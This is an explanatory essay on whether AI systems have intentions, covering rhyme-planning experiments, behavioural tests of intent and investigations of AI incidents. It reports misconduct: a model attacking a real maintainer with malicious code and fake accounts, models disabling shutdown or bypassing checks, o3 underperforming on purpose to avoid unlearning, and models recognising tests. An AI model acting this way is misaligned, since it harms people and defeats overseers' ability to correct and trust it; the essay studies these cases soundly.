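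The range in time is short. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Williams found evidence of both kinds of state concerning content at least ten tokens ahead, which is less than a sentence. The range in abstraction is easier to see, since the vector for opposites leaves the word open, whereas the feature for "rabbit" specifies it.

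Output features work much like intentions in planning because they affect one another as ends and means do. A feature for the required rhyme activates features for several words that would satisfy it, and those features influence the words leading up to the rhyme. The research on function vectors did not look for such relations.

Commitment is the weakest mark for both. At the end of the carrot line, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are all active and all influence what follows. Williams suggests that in ten attempts the model might end with "rabbit" seven times and with another word the other three times. Always choosing the most probable word would remove this variation, but the features would still compete inside the network. They are more like the sentry's wishes to spend the same leave at the coast and in the mountains than like a decision about where to go.

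In his paper's abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams calls the result "mixed" because the states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ones. He and five co-authors go further in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, arguing that at least some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art.

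### Experiments on planned rhymes and answers

Anthropic's evidence about rhymes came from a few examples in one model that outsiders could not examine. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 publicly available models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They divide planning into forward planning, in which an early internal state helps produce a particular later word, and backward planning, in which that state also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

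The researchers chose ten families of rhyming words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each. They ran 85 lines from each family through a model and averaged its internal activity at the end of the line. To shift a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they calculated

*s* = 1.5 × (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

where *a*₁ is the average activity for lines that rhyme with "sick" and *a*₂ the average for lines that rhyme with "pain". They took one of the remaining 20 lines, added *s* to the model's activity at a single token near the end of the line, and let the model write the next line. This technique is called steering. They collected 1,000 couplets for each pair of rhyme families.

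The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering, except for two models that already rhymed poorly. In one example, Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, followed a line about a house of reddish brick by writing that the house stood for years "enduring every trick". With steering, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

Maar and colleagues then checked whether the earlier words in the second line had changed to suit the new rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the ending. The model chose the new rhyme for steered lines about as often as it chose the original rhyme for unsteered lines, which is evidence of backward planning.

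The researchers found a similar effect when the models answered questions. They used pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". Steering the models at the question mark changed both the answer and how often they wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. The effect appeared in all 23 models, including those with only 1 billion parameters, though planning was weaker in smaller models. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme plan. Changing the output of those two heads alone reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering in the four couplets they analysed.

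It is less clear what the steering altered. It worked in every model at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing the activity there might make the model continue as though the first line had ended in "pain". A poet who misheard the first line would also write a different second line, without anyone having directly changed his plans.

Results in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) make this worry more serious. Ma and Rui tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break after the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched up to 63 percent of the second lines to the other rhyme, with a margin of error of about 15 points. In every other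 model it had almost no effect. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there, and relied on the rhyme word itself throughout. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui did not test.

A model that keeps going back to the rhyme word may still be working towards the rhyme if the words it writes on the way suit it. But it need not have stored a separate plan before starting the line.

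A model can have information without using it, which also weakens some broader claims about planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal state after reading a prompt contains information about its whole answer, such as how long it will be and which characters a story will include. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that such findings don't establish planning. If a model always counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though counting doesn't require a plan.

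Hanna and Ameisen require evidence that an internal state causes both the later word and a suitable lead-up to it. They studied Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Models that had chosen "an" correctly did worse when the researchers turned off the features for the planned word, and models did much better in cases they had failed when the researchers strengthened those features. On a similar task, some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

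The result was different for couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time. But the rest of the second line was no better suited to the new rhyme, since the steered models were just as likely to reach it from the original wording as from the changed wording. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models rarely plan several tokens ahead.

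This conflicts with the backward planning that Maar and colleagues report, perhaps partly because the methods differ. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed some of them, so their steering may have changed only part of what carried the rhyme. Maar and colleagues changed everything that differed on average between two sets of lines, which gives a stronger effect but makes it harder to know what they changed. There is good evidence that models prepare for the next word or two, but researchers still dispute whether most models shape a whole line towards its ending.

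### Commitment and longer tasks

Even if a model plans its rhymes, the state involved lasts for one line and competes with other states, whereas Bratman's driver keeps to her plan all week. Someone could reasonably say that nothing in the rhyme experiments counts as a commitment.

Friedman and Duede think Williams was too quick to judge against the models. People often keep a Plan B in mind, and it affects how they carry out Plan A. The lieutenant might hold the bridge but keep a few men near the ford. Perhaps the features for "habit" and "grab it" are fallbacks of this kind. The comparison is fair, but the lieutenant has chosen the bridge and will turn to the ford only if something goes wrong. To show that a model does the same, researchers would need to find that one option is in control and that the others take over when it fails. Several features being active at once could also mean that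 the model has not chosen any option. Friedman and Duede accept that looking at these states in isolation cannot settle the question, and they want researchers to study behaviour in many different situations.

Jacopin (2026) finds more stability than Williams's verdict suggests. In two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the network settles on an output early, particular attention heads maintain the choice, and no layer corrects it. This resembles the part of commitment that involves sticking to a choice. But a committed person can still reconsider when she has a good reason, as the lieutenant does when the bridge falls, and the models' choice lacks this flexibility because no later layer can correct it.

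The agents of 2026 carry out tasks that take many steps and can last for hours, and their training may have pushed them to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen point out that poor planning does a model little harm as long as the training software keeps supplying the correct next word. When a model trains on its own output, its earlier mistakes affect everything that follows, including its score. They suggest that this puts more pressure on the model to plan, though they did not test the idea. Maar and colleagues found that models scored higher on planning after being trained to follow instructions. The models in these experiments were also much smaller than those that run the leading agents, and planning increased with size.

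An agent can also write down its goal and reread it at every step. The captain's machine might record that the convoy has to be across by dawn, and the note would remain after the activity that produced it had ended. A functionalist has no reason to require that an intention be entirely inside the network. If the network and its notes together keep the machine looking for a crossing and stop it from sending the trucks elsewhere, they do much of what an intention does. The machine's commitment could then last all night, even if no single state inside the network did.

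But a system's written plan may have little to do with what it does. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often gave reasoning that justified the answer without mentioning the nudge. Working on a long task doesn't prove commitment either, since a thermostat can run for years. Even if the bridge stands until morning, the captain may still not know which goal the machine had.

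## Testing for intent by changing the situation

The captain could find out why her lieutenant is guarding the bridge by telling him that the convoy has already crossed somewhere else and seeing whether he stays. She wouldn't need to know anything about his brain. Some philosophers and computer scientists think people can work out a machine's intentions in the same way, from what it does and what it would do if things were different, without first settling what goes on inside it.

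### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, gave this position its best-known form. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of nature, which is enough to predict where a dropped hammer will land. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, as people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. A person playing a chess computer cannot trace its circuits, but if she assumes that it wants to win and can see the board, she can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

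Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. He still thought its inner workings were worth studying, because they explain why the stance works.

Critics object that the view is too generous, because a thermostat also behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted that it does want this, in a very thin sense, but the design stance already predicts everything a thermostat will do. The captain's difficulty is more practical, because while the bridge stands, "it wants to hold the bridge" and "it wants the convoy to cross" predict the same behaviour, and the intentional stance supports both. She needs a change in the situation that makes the predictions differ.

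### Making another action just as good

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this idea into a definition. It covers the intention with which an agent acts, as when the officer checks the boats with the intention of crossing, but not plans for the distant future. In their first version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow.

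In another example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurers were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light the fire if something else were going to destroy the car. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. In legal terms, the definition covers direct intent and leaves out oblique intent. It also distinguishes between the two bombers in the discussion of double effect. The terror bomber could stay at his base if the civilians were going to die anyway, while the tactical bomber would still have to fly.

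A system can intend the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot whose task is to fetch coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. It gets the beans intentionally, because it could skip that step if someone had already supplied them. By the same reasoning, it intentionally resists being switched off. AI safety researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals, and worry that a machine could acquire them without anyone asking for them.

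The agent's beliefs also matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was and had no wish to hit him. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the definition to the world as the agent believes it to be. As far as Louis knew, hitting the pedestrian would do nothing to kill his uncle, so when he hit him he did not intend the pedestrian's death or his uncle's.

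### Several reasons for one act

This first version fails when someone acts for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to make her friends think well of her and to get a tax deduction. None of these reasons alone would persuade her to give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about.

Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the gift costs her 3, so giving leaves her 3 better off. If she could keep her money and have one of the benefits anyway, she would be only 2 better off, so she would still give. This is true whichever benefit she is guaranteed, so the first version implies that she intended none of them. But if she could keep her money and have two of the benefits, she would be 4 better off and would not give.

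Ward and colleagues therefore let the guarantee cover a set of outcomes. Alice intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that, if guaranteed, would make another action just as good, and no smaller set within it would be enough. Any two of her three benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. The mailing list never belongs to such a set, because removing it would make no difference.

The definition also has to specify the settings, meaning the particular circumstances, in which the agent intends an outcome, because an outcome the agent wants can happen by luck. For example, a spy sends an enemy submarine false directions to steer it into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. When the mines are to the east, he intends the submarine to go east. But if the signal doesn't arrive and the submarine sails into the mines by chance, the spy did not bring that about intentionally,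 because it would have happened whatever he did.

The full definition compares policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent will do in each situation it might meet. An agent that follows policy *π* intends the outcomes in a set *Y*, in the settings *W*, if there is some alternative policy *π̂* for which

E[*U* | *π*] ≤ E[*U* | *π̂*, with *Y* = *Y*(*π*) in *W*]

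and if no smaller *Y* or *W* would also satisfy this. Here *U* is utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent, and E is its expected value, the average over everything that might happen. The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it follows. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings *W*, the outcomes in *Y* still turned out as they would have under *π*. If the right side is at least as large, the agent has no reason left to prefer *π*.

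Bob's fire shows why the sets have to be minimal. Suppose he values the insurance money at 100 and the trouble and risk of starting the fire at −20, so the left side is 80. If *Y* contains only the payment, leaving the garage alone is worth 100 and the inequality holds. If *Y* contains only the wrecked car, leaving the garage alone is worth nothing and the inequality fails. It holds again if *Y* contains both the payment and the car, so without the rule about minimal sets, Bob would count as having intended to wreck the car. The rule excludes the car because the payment alone is enough to satisfy the inequality.

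Ward and colleagues also prove that a diagram of what affects what can rule out an intention. An agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. The diagram cannot establish an intention, because an agent may be able to influence something useful to it and still act for other reasons.

### Repairs to an earlier definition

The idea of fixing outcomes in a causal model came largely from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They first identify which variables the agent intends to affect, using much the same comparison as Ward and colleagues. They then define the intended value of each of those variables as the best one the agent considers possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient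 dies during the operation, the surgeon did not intend the death, because survival was the better possibility.

Ward and colleagues object to the second step. They describe an algorithm that chooses videos and does well when the user keeps watching. It does best when users fall asleep with the app running, but its choice of videos cannot make them fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends people to watch while asleep, which it cannot influence, but does not intend them to watch while awake, which is why it chose the videos. Under the newer definition, it intends them to watch while awake and not while asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

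Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge other difficulties, including one from a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. Whether the person who pulls the lever intends to kill him depends on how the model is built. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, she intends only the collision. If it treats them as a single event, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest the second model for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving. Two investigators who choose different models could both apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether a killing was intended.

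The answer also depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. Suppose a man chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if the alternative is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. Ward and colleagues keep this choice of alternatives in their definition. If the machine guards the bridge, the captain would have to decide whether to compare that with doing nothing or with guarding the ford.

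The rule about minimal sets also has an awkward consequence. A student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job, and she values both. Guaranteeing the grades would also guarantee the job, so guaranteeing the grades alone would be enough to make her stop studying. Under the rule, she therefore doesn't count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she enjoys about the grades from their use in getting work. Ward and colleagues use the same rule, so they would need a similar fix. The same problem could arise with a machine that earned points both for holding the bridge and for getting the convoy across.

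### Ashton's requirements

Hal Ashton of University College London approached the problem from criminal law. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, lists what a definition would need in order to be useful when a self-taught algorithm does harm. Ward and colleagues measure their definition against seven of these requirements:

| Requirement | Ward and colleagues' definition |
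|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | Met, since the action must be a cause in the agent's own model |
| The result may be unlikely | Met, since any chance above zero is enough |
| The agent's own beliefs settle what it could foresee | Met |
| Intent does not depend on success | Met, since the agent's model matters and not what really happened |
| Necessary means count as intended | Met |
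| Near-certain side effects can count as obliquely intended | Not met |
| Intending a future result requires commitment | Met, on the ground that the agent chooses a whole policy |

The requirement about unlikely results covers cases such as an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits, the low odds should not prevent a finding of intent.

The definition does not require commitment in Bratman's sense, so the claim about commitment is weaker than it looks. A policy fixes what the agent will do later, but a thermostat also has a policy.

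The definition deliberately leaves out side effects, which limits its use to an army. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue a single objective and lack common sense. He therefore adds a definition of oblique intent. Suppose someone puts an unreliable bomb on an airliner to claim the insurance on the plane. The bomb will probably fail and the passengers will probably survive. But if his plan succeeds, they will almost certainly die, so by Ashton's definition he obliquely intends their deaths. An army would need a test of this kind to judge a machine that sent forty trucks through the wheat, because the machine would choose the same route even if the crop were going to be ruined anyway.

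Ashton's definition of direct intent is also broader. It covers any agent that aimed at the result or could have chosen an action less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the second condition because courts cannot observe a defendant's aim and have to infer it from what he chose. Read literally, though, this condition would mean that Bob directly intended to wreck Alice's car, since he could have left the garage alone. Ward and colleagues' comparison separates aims from side effects more clearly.

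### From beliefs to behaviour

The definition so far depends on what the agent believes and values, which people don't know about a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses only behaviour, so nobody has to know the system's utilities or examine its internal states. The investigator fixes an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller change to the environment would have had this effect, the system "behaviourally intends" the outcome.

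They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility after every possible change to its environment. It must also depart from its fallback policy only when it gains by doing so.

For the proof, first suppose that the system changes its behaviour once an outcome is fixed, although it never intended that outcome. Its old policy would then still be strictly better than the new one, so an optimal system would not have switched. Now suppose that it did intend the outcome. Once the outcome is fixed, some alternative is at least as good as the old policy. If the alternative is better, an optimal system switches to it. If the two are equally good, the system might keep its old policy, like a lieutenant who stays at the bridge after the convoy has crossed because he has no other task. The second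 condition rules this out.

No real machine is optimal after every possible change, so the theorem describes an ideal for comparison. A system that falls short of it may change its behaviour because it is confused, or fail to change because it did not notice what happened. Ward and colleagues also accept that the behavioural version covers a very wide range of systems. A mousetrap fails the test because it stays set even when someone leaves dead mice beside it. But a thermostat passes because it turns the boiler off when a wood stove keeps the room at 20 degrees, so it behaviourally intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues reply that the test suits a system better the more it resembles a rational agent. This is essentially Dennett's answer, and it makes intention a matter of degree.

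### The coin, the ambulance and the banana

Ward and colleagues first apply the test to experiments that other researchers had run on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right of the level, and a program trained on this version became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its trainers did not want.

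In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so pursuing either goal earned the same score, as with the bridge and the convoy in the captain's case. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, so that it was sure to get it, the program still carried on to the right. By the behavioural test, it did not intend to get the coin. A second program had trained on levels with the coin in many different places. When the coin was directly in front of it, this program no longer headed for the end of the level, so it did intend to get the coin.

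Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes, which would be impractical. Their result shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first program's behaviour. The coin might still have been one reason among several, as the tax deduction was for Alice.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They argue that GPT-4 roughly satisfies the theorem's conditions because it adapts to many kinds of task, though they concede it is unclear how far this holds. They counted a change in the meaning of its reply as a change of policy.

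In one conversation, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When Ward and colleagues added to his message that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin, provided he was not allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help, because its advice changed once help was certain.

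In another conversation, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit used in smoothies. If the user mentioned a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. If he suggested an apple, it hinted again, at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. The apple makes this a better experiment than the one about the ambulance, because it shows that GPT-4 did not stop hinting just because the user had named a fruit.

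The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered him towards "monkey" and, once he had said that, towards "banana". GPT-4 treated "monkey" the way the coffee robot treated its beans.

These were short demonstrations with a single model, and they do not settle the dispute over what is inside it. Keshet could accept every result and reply that GPT-4 had learned from human text how people behave when they get what they want. That would not matter under the behavioural definition, and it might not matter to the captain either, as long as the machine kept behaving this way at the river.

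### When the added words change something else

Ward and colleagues also report a case in which the test seems to go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and GPT-4 translated it into English. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user said he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was already settled, so by the test GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make an explosive, although it was more likely only translating.

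Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for making an explosive until the user named it. It would then be like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and it would not have intended to teach anyone to make C-4. Or it may have known all along, and naming the explosive may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, both of which its training had rewarded. In that case, they say, it may have instructed the user intentionally. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so the test cannot show which is correct.

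The trouble comes from how the researchers guaranteed the outcome. In CoinRun they could move the coin without changing anything else. With a language model they had to add words, and words that guarantee an outcome can also draw attention to a danger, suggest a different kind of user or change the task. One remedy would be to add a sentence that names C-4 but leaves the user ignorant of how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, the name caused the refusal, not the guarantee.

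Later work shows that one added sentence can easily change what a model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model at 240 points in its reasoning about moves on a grid, added a sentence and made it choose at once. One version of the sentence asserted that the model's second choice was the correct move, without changing the grid or guaranteeing any outcome. The main analysis covered 201 cases in which the model had originally gone on to make a different move. The added sentence changed the model's top choice every time the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was 95 percent or more.

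A changed reply is therefore weak evidence of intent on its own. The evidence is stronger if similar sentences that do not guarantee the outcome do not change the behaviour, and if the result holds across many wordings. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related recommendation for research on "scheming", in which AI systems appear to pursue hidden goals. It urges researchers to vary how direct, conflicting or ambiguous their instructions are and to measure how often the harmful behaviour appears, instead of inventing striking scenarios that invite it.

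### Replaying an incident with newer models

After an accident, investigators have only one record of what the machine did, and it may fit several intentions. For such cases, *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a method that scores how much power an agent had over an outcome and how far its behaviour suggests that it intended that outcome. If the record contains too little evidence, the method generates variations on the events and examines how the agent would behave in them.

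The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, carried out a large investigation of a similar kind in 2026. It had been testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

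This suggests an innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident with another program standing in for the internet. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

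After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

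If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. The replays are therefore evidence against the innocent explanation, but they are not conclusive, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still fail to use the same information in the middle of a long task. GPT-4 may similarly have translated the French text without registering what it was for. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked without any reasoning about real harm, and often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

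The replays also don't show that Mythos 5 intended to harm anyone. They varied what it knew about its target, whereas Ward and colleagues' test would guarantee an outcome. An investigator could give the model the flag and see whether it dropped the attack. If it did, the attack was a means to the flag. The investigator could then test whether harming the maintainer was itself an aim by offering the model an equally easy route to the flag that harmed nobody. If it took that route, the harm had probably been a side effect, and whether it was obliquely intended would depend on what the model knew during the attack.

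All such tests depend on the system believing that the changed situation is real. A lieutenant who suspects that the captain's message is an exercise may leave the bridge because he thinks she wants to see him do it. Newer models often recognise tests. Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not attack in any of the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating it. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

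## Telling absent intent from unread intent and misunderstood orders

Suppose an AI system plans a strike on an enemy ammunition depot, an officer approves the plan, and the explosions wreck a hospital nearby. Investigators could explain the damage in three ways:

- The system had no intent towards the hospital and worked from bad inputs. Its map was two years old and showed the building as an empty warehouse.
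- The system had an intent that nobody could read. Its map was current, and it chose this strike because damage to the hospital would keep the fire crews busy while the depot burned. The plan it gave the officer left this out.
- The system misunderstood its order. The officer told it to spare "the hospital", meaning this one, and it spared a field hospital that an earlier message had mentioned.

People who agree with Searle or Keshet that machines have no intent can still use this distinction, because the choice of strike either depended on damaging the hospital or didn't, whatever they call that dependence.

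Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the map was out of date, the army needs better testing, including tests on sites whose use has recently changed. If the system was using the hospital, the army needs interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. If the system confused two hospitals, the officer needs to give clearer orders and ask for a back brief that lists the buildings the system will spare.

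The wrong remedy may be useless or harmful. A newer map would help a system that uses the hospital to predict where the fire crews will go. An order to spare every hospital has no effect on a hospital that the map shows as a warehouse. A back brief would expose confusion between two hospitals, but a system could restate its order correctly without mentioning the fire crews.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses a simpler division. It calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's wishes, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way round the filter. The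 old map and the misunderstood order both count as mistakes under this division, although they need different repairs.

Running the planner many times would reveal only a little about its intent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and a random part, to find out whether models fail by pursuing wrong goals or by acting incoherently. A planner that hit the hospital in three runs out of a hundred would look more erratic than purposeful. But one that hit it every time might just have an outdated map, which would produce the same error in every run.

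*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a response on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a model that never took in the relevant facts from one that took them in and did harm anyway because its values were wrong. In a model that missed the facts, the internal features connected with safety would show little activity because nothing had triggered them. Likewise, if researchers found no trace of a hospital in the planner's internal activity, they would have a reason to suspect an error in the map.

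### Confusion and intent in real models

Researchers have often found an ordinary cause for behaviour that at first looked sinister. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten such cases. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The cause of what looked like self-preservation was confusion over whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and the models stopped interfering once the instructions gave the shutdown priority. In another, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had orders to use only one tool and broke them when the tool failed. It obeyed once the orders covered what to do if that happened.

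A third case resembles a back brief. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. It often copied material from the sample questions into the prompt, which raised the score without improving the older model's ability. When the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The essay attributes the copying to poor judgement. That is plausible, but the same change could occur if the model had already recognised that it shouldn't copy and stopped only because it had to account for it.

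*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) offers further support for better orders. It tested whether AI programmers would leave code alone when the bug they had been told to fix did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change 61.5 percent of the time with the least reasoning and 65.8 percent with the most, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about 7 points. Rewording the task to say that doing nothing was an acceptable result helped considerably more.

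However, an improvement after a change of wording doesn't prove that the model was confused. Researchers have argued over this with OpenAI's o3, which sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose in an arithmetic test. A document available to the model warned that if a model scored above 50 percent, developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. o3 may have been trying to avoid those consequences, or it may have taken the warning as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

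*Why did my model do that* favoured the second explanation. Its researchers added a note to the document's history in which the developers said they were removing the warning so that the model wouldn't see it, but that the policy still applied. A high score therefore had the same consequences, but the warning no longer looked like an instruction, and the model stopped making deliberate errors.

A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that some change of wording will nearly always make bad behaviour disappear. He also reported results from prompts that did not mention deployment. With many of these, o3 still underperformed when a high score would prevent its deployment or make it lose knowledge, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. The post's researchers agreed that these results answered one of their objections, and they withdrew their claim that confusion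 fully explained o3's behaviour. The two sides still disagreed about how strongly the evidence suggested that o3 had an aim.

Even if a model improves gradually as the instructions not to underperform become firmer, both explanations remain possible. Firmer instructions could reduce the model's confusion, or they could give it a stronger reason to set aside an aim of its own. An officer who rewrites her order until the planner spares the hospital would likewise not know which of these had happened.

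*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, describes a more careful way to investigate. The researchers read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change the situation to test each one. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking was told to add an automatic check to a software project and save its work. The project already contained many errors, and the check blocked saving until they were fixed. In 13 percent of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions.

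The researchers first checked whether Kimi had misunderstood the task. When they asked it what someone else in that position should do, it never said to leave the errors alone, so it seems to have known what the task required. When they reduced the number of errors, Kimi evaded the check less often, as they would expect if it was avoiding work. Finally, they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after evading the check than after doing the job properly. They found no good evidence that Kimi believed it was going against the user's wishes, but it may have recognised the test or found the choice confusing.

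The researchers had no independent record of why Kimi acted as it did, so they relied on several different experiments pointing to the same cause. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AuditBench* by implanting hidden behaviours in 56 models, so investigators can check their conclusions against what was implanted. An army investigating a wrecked hospital would have no such record to check its conclusions against.

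### Maoz's intention gap

Armed forces often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an AI system's proposal before a weapon acts on it. In *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War* (*MIT Technology Review*, April 2026), the neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues that nobody understands the inner workings of these systems well enough for the approval to mean much. An officer who cannot know what the system is set to do is approving only a description of the strike, which may leave out the part she would have refused. Maoz uses the term "intention gap" for the difference between what a system is set to do and what its operator understands or meant.

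*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whom supporters of human approval often have in mind. In 1983 a computer system reported an American missile launch. Petrov judged correctly that the report was false and did not pass it on. He did not need to know how the computer worked, because he was judging whether missiles were on their way. In the hospital case, everything the officer sees may be true. The depot is a military target, and the strike will probably destroy it. But she doesn't know why the system chose this strike over another, and she can't learn that from more reconnaissance of the depot.

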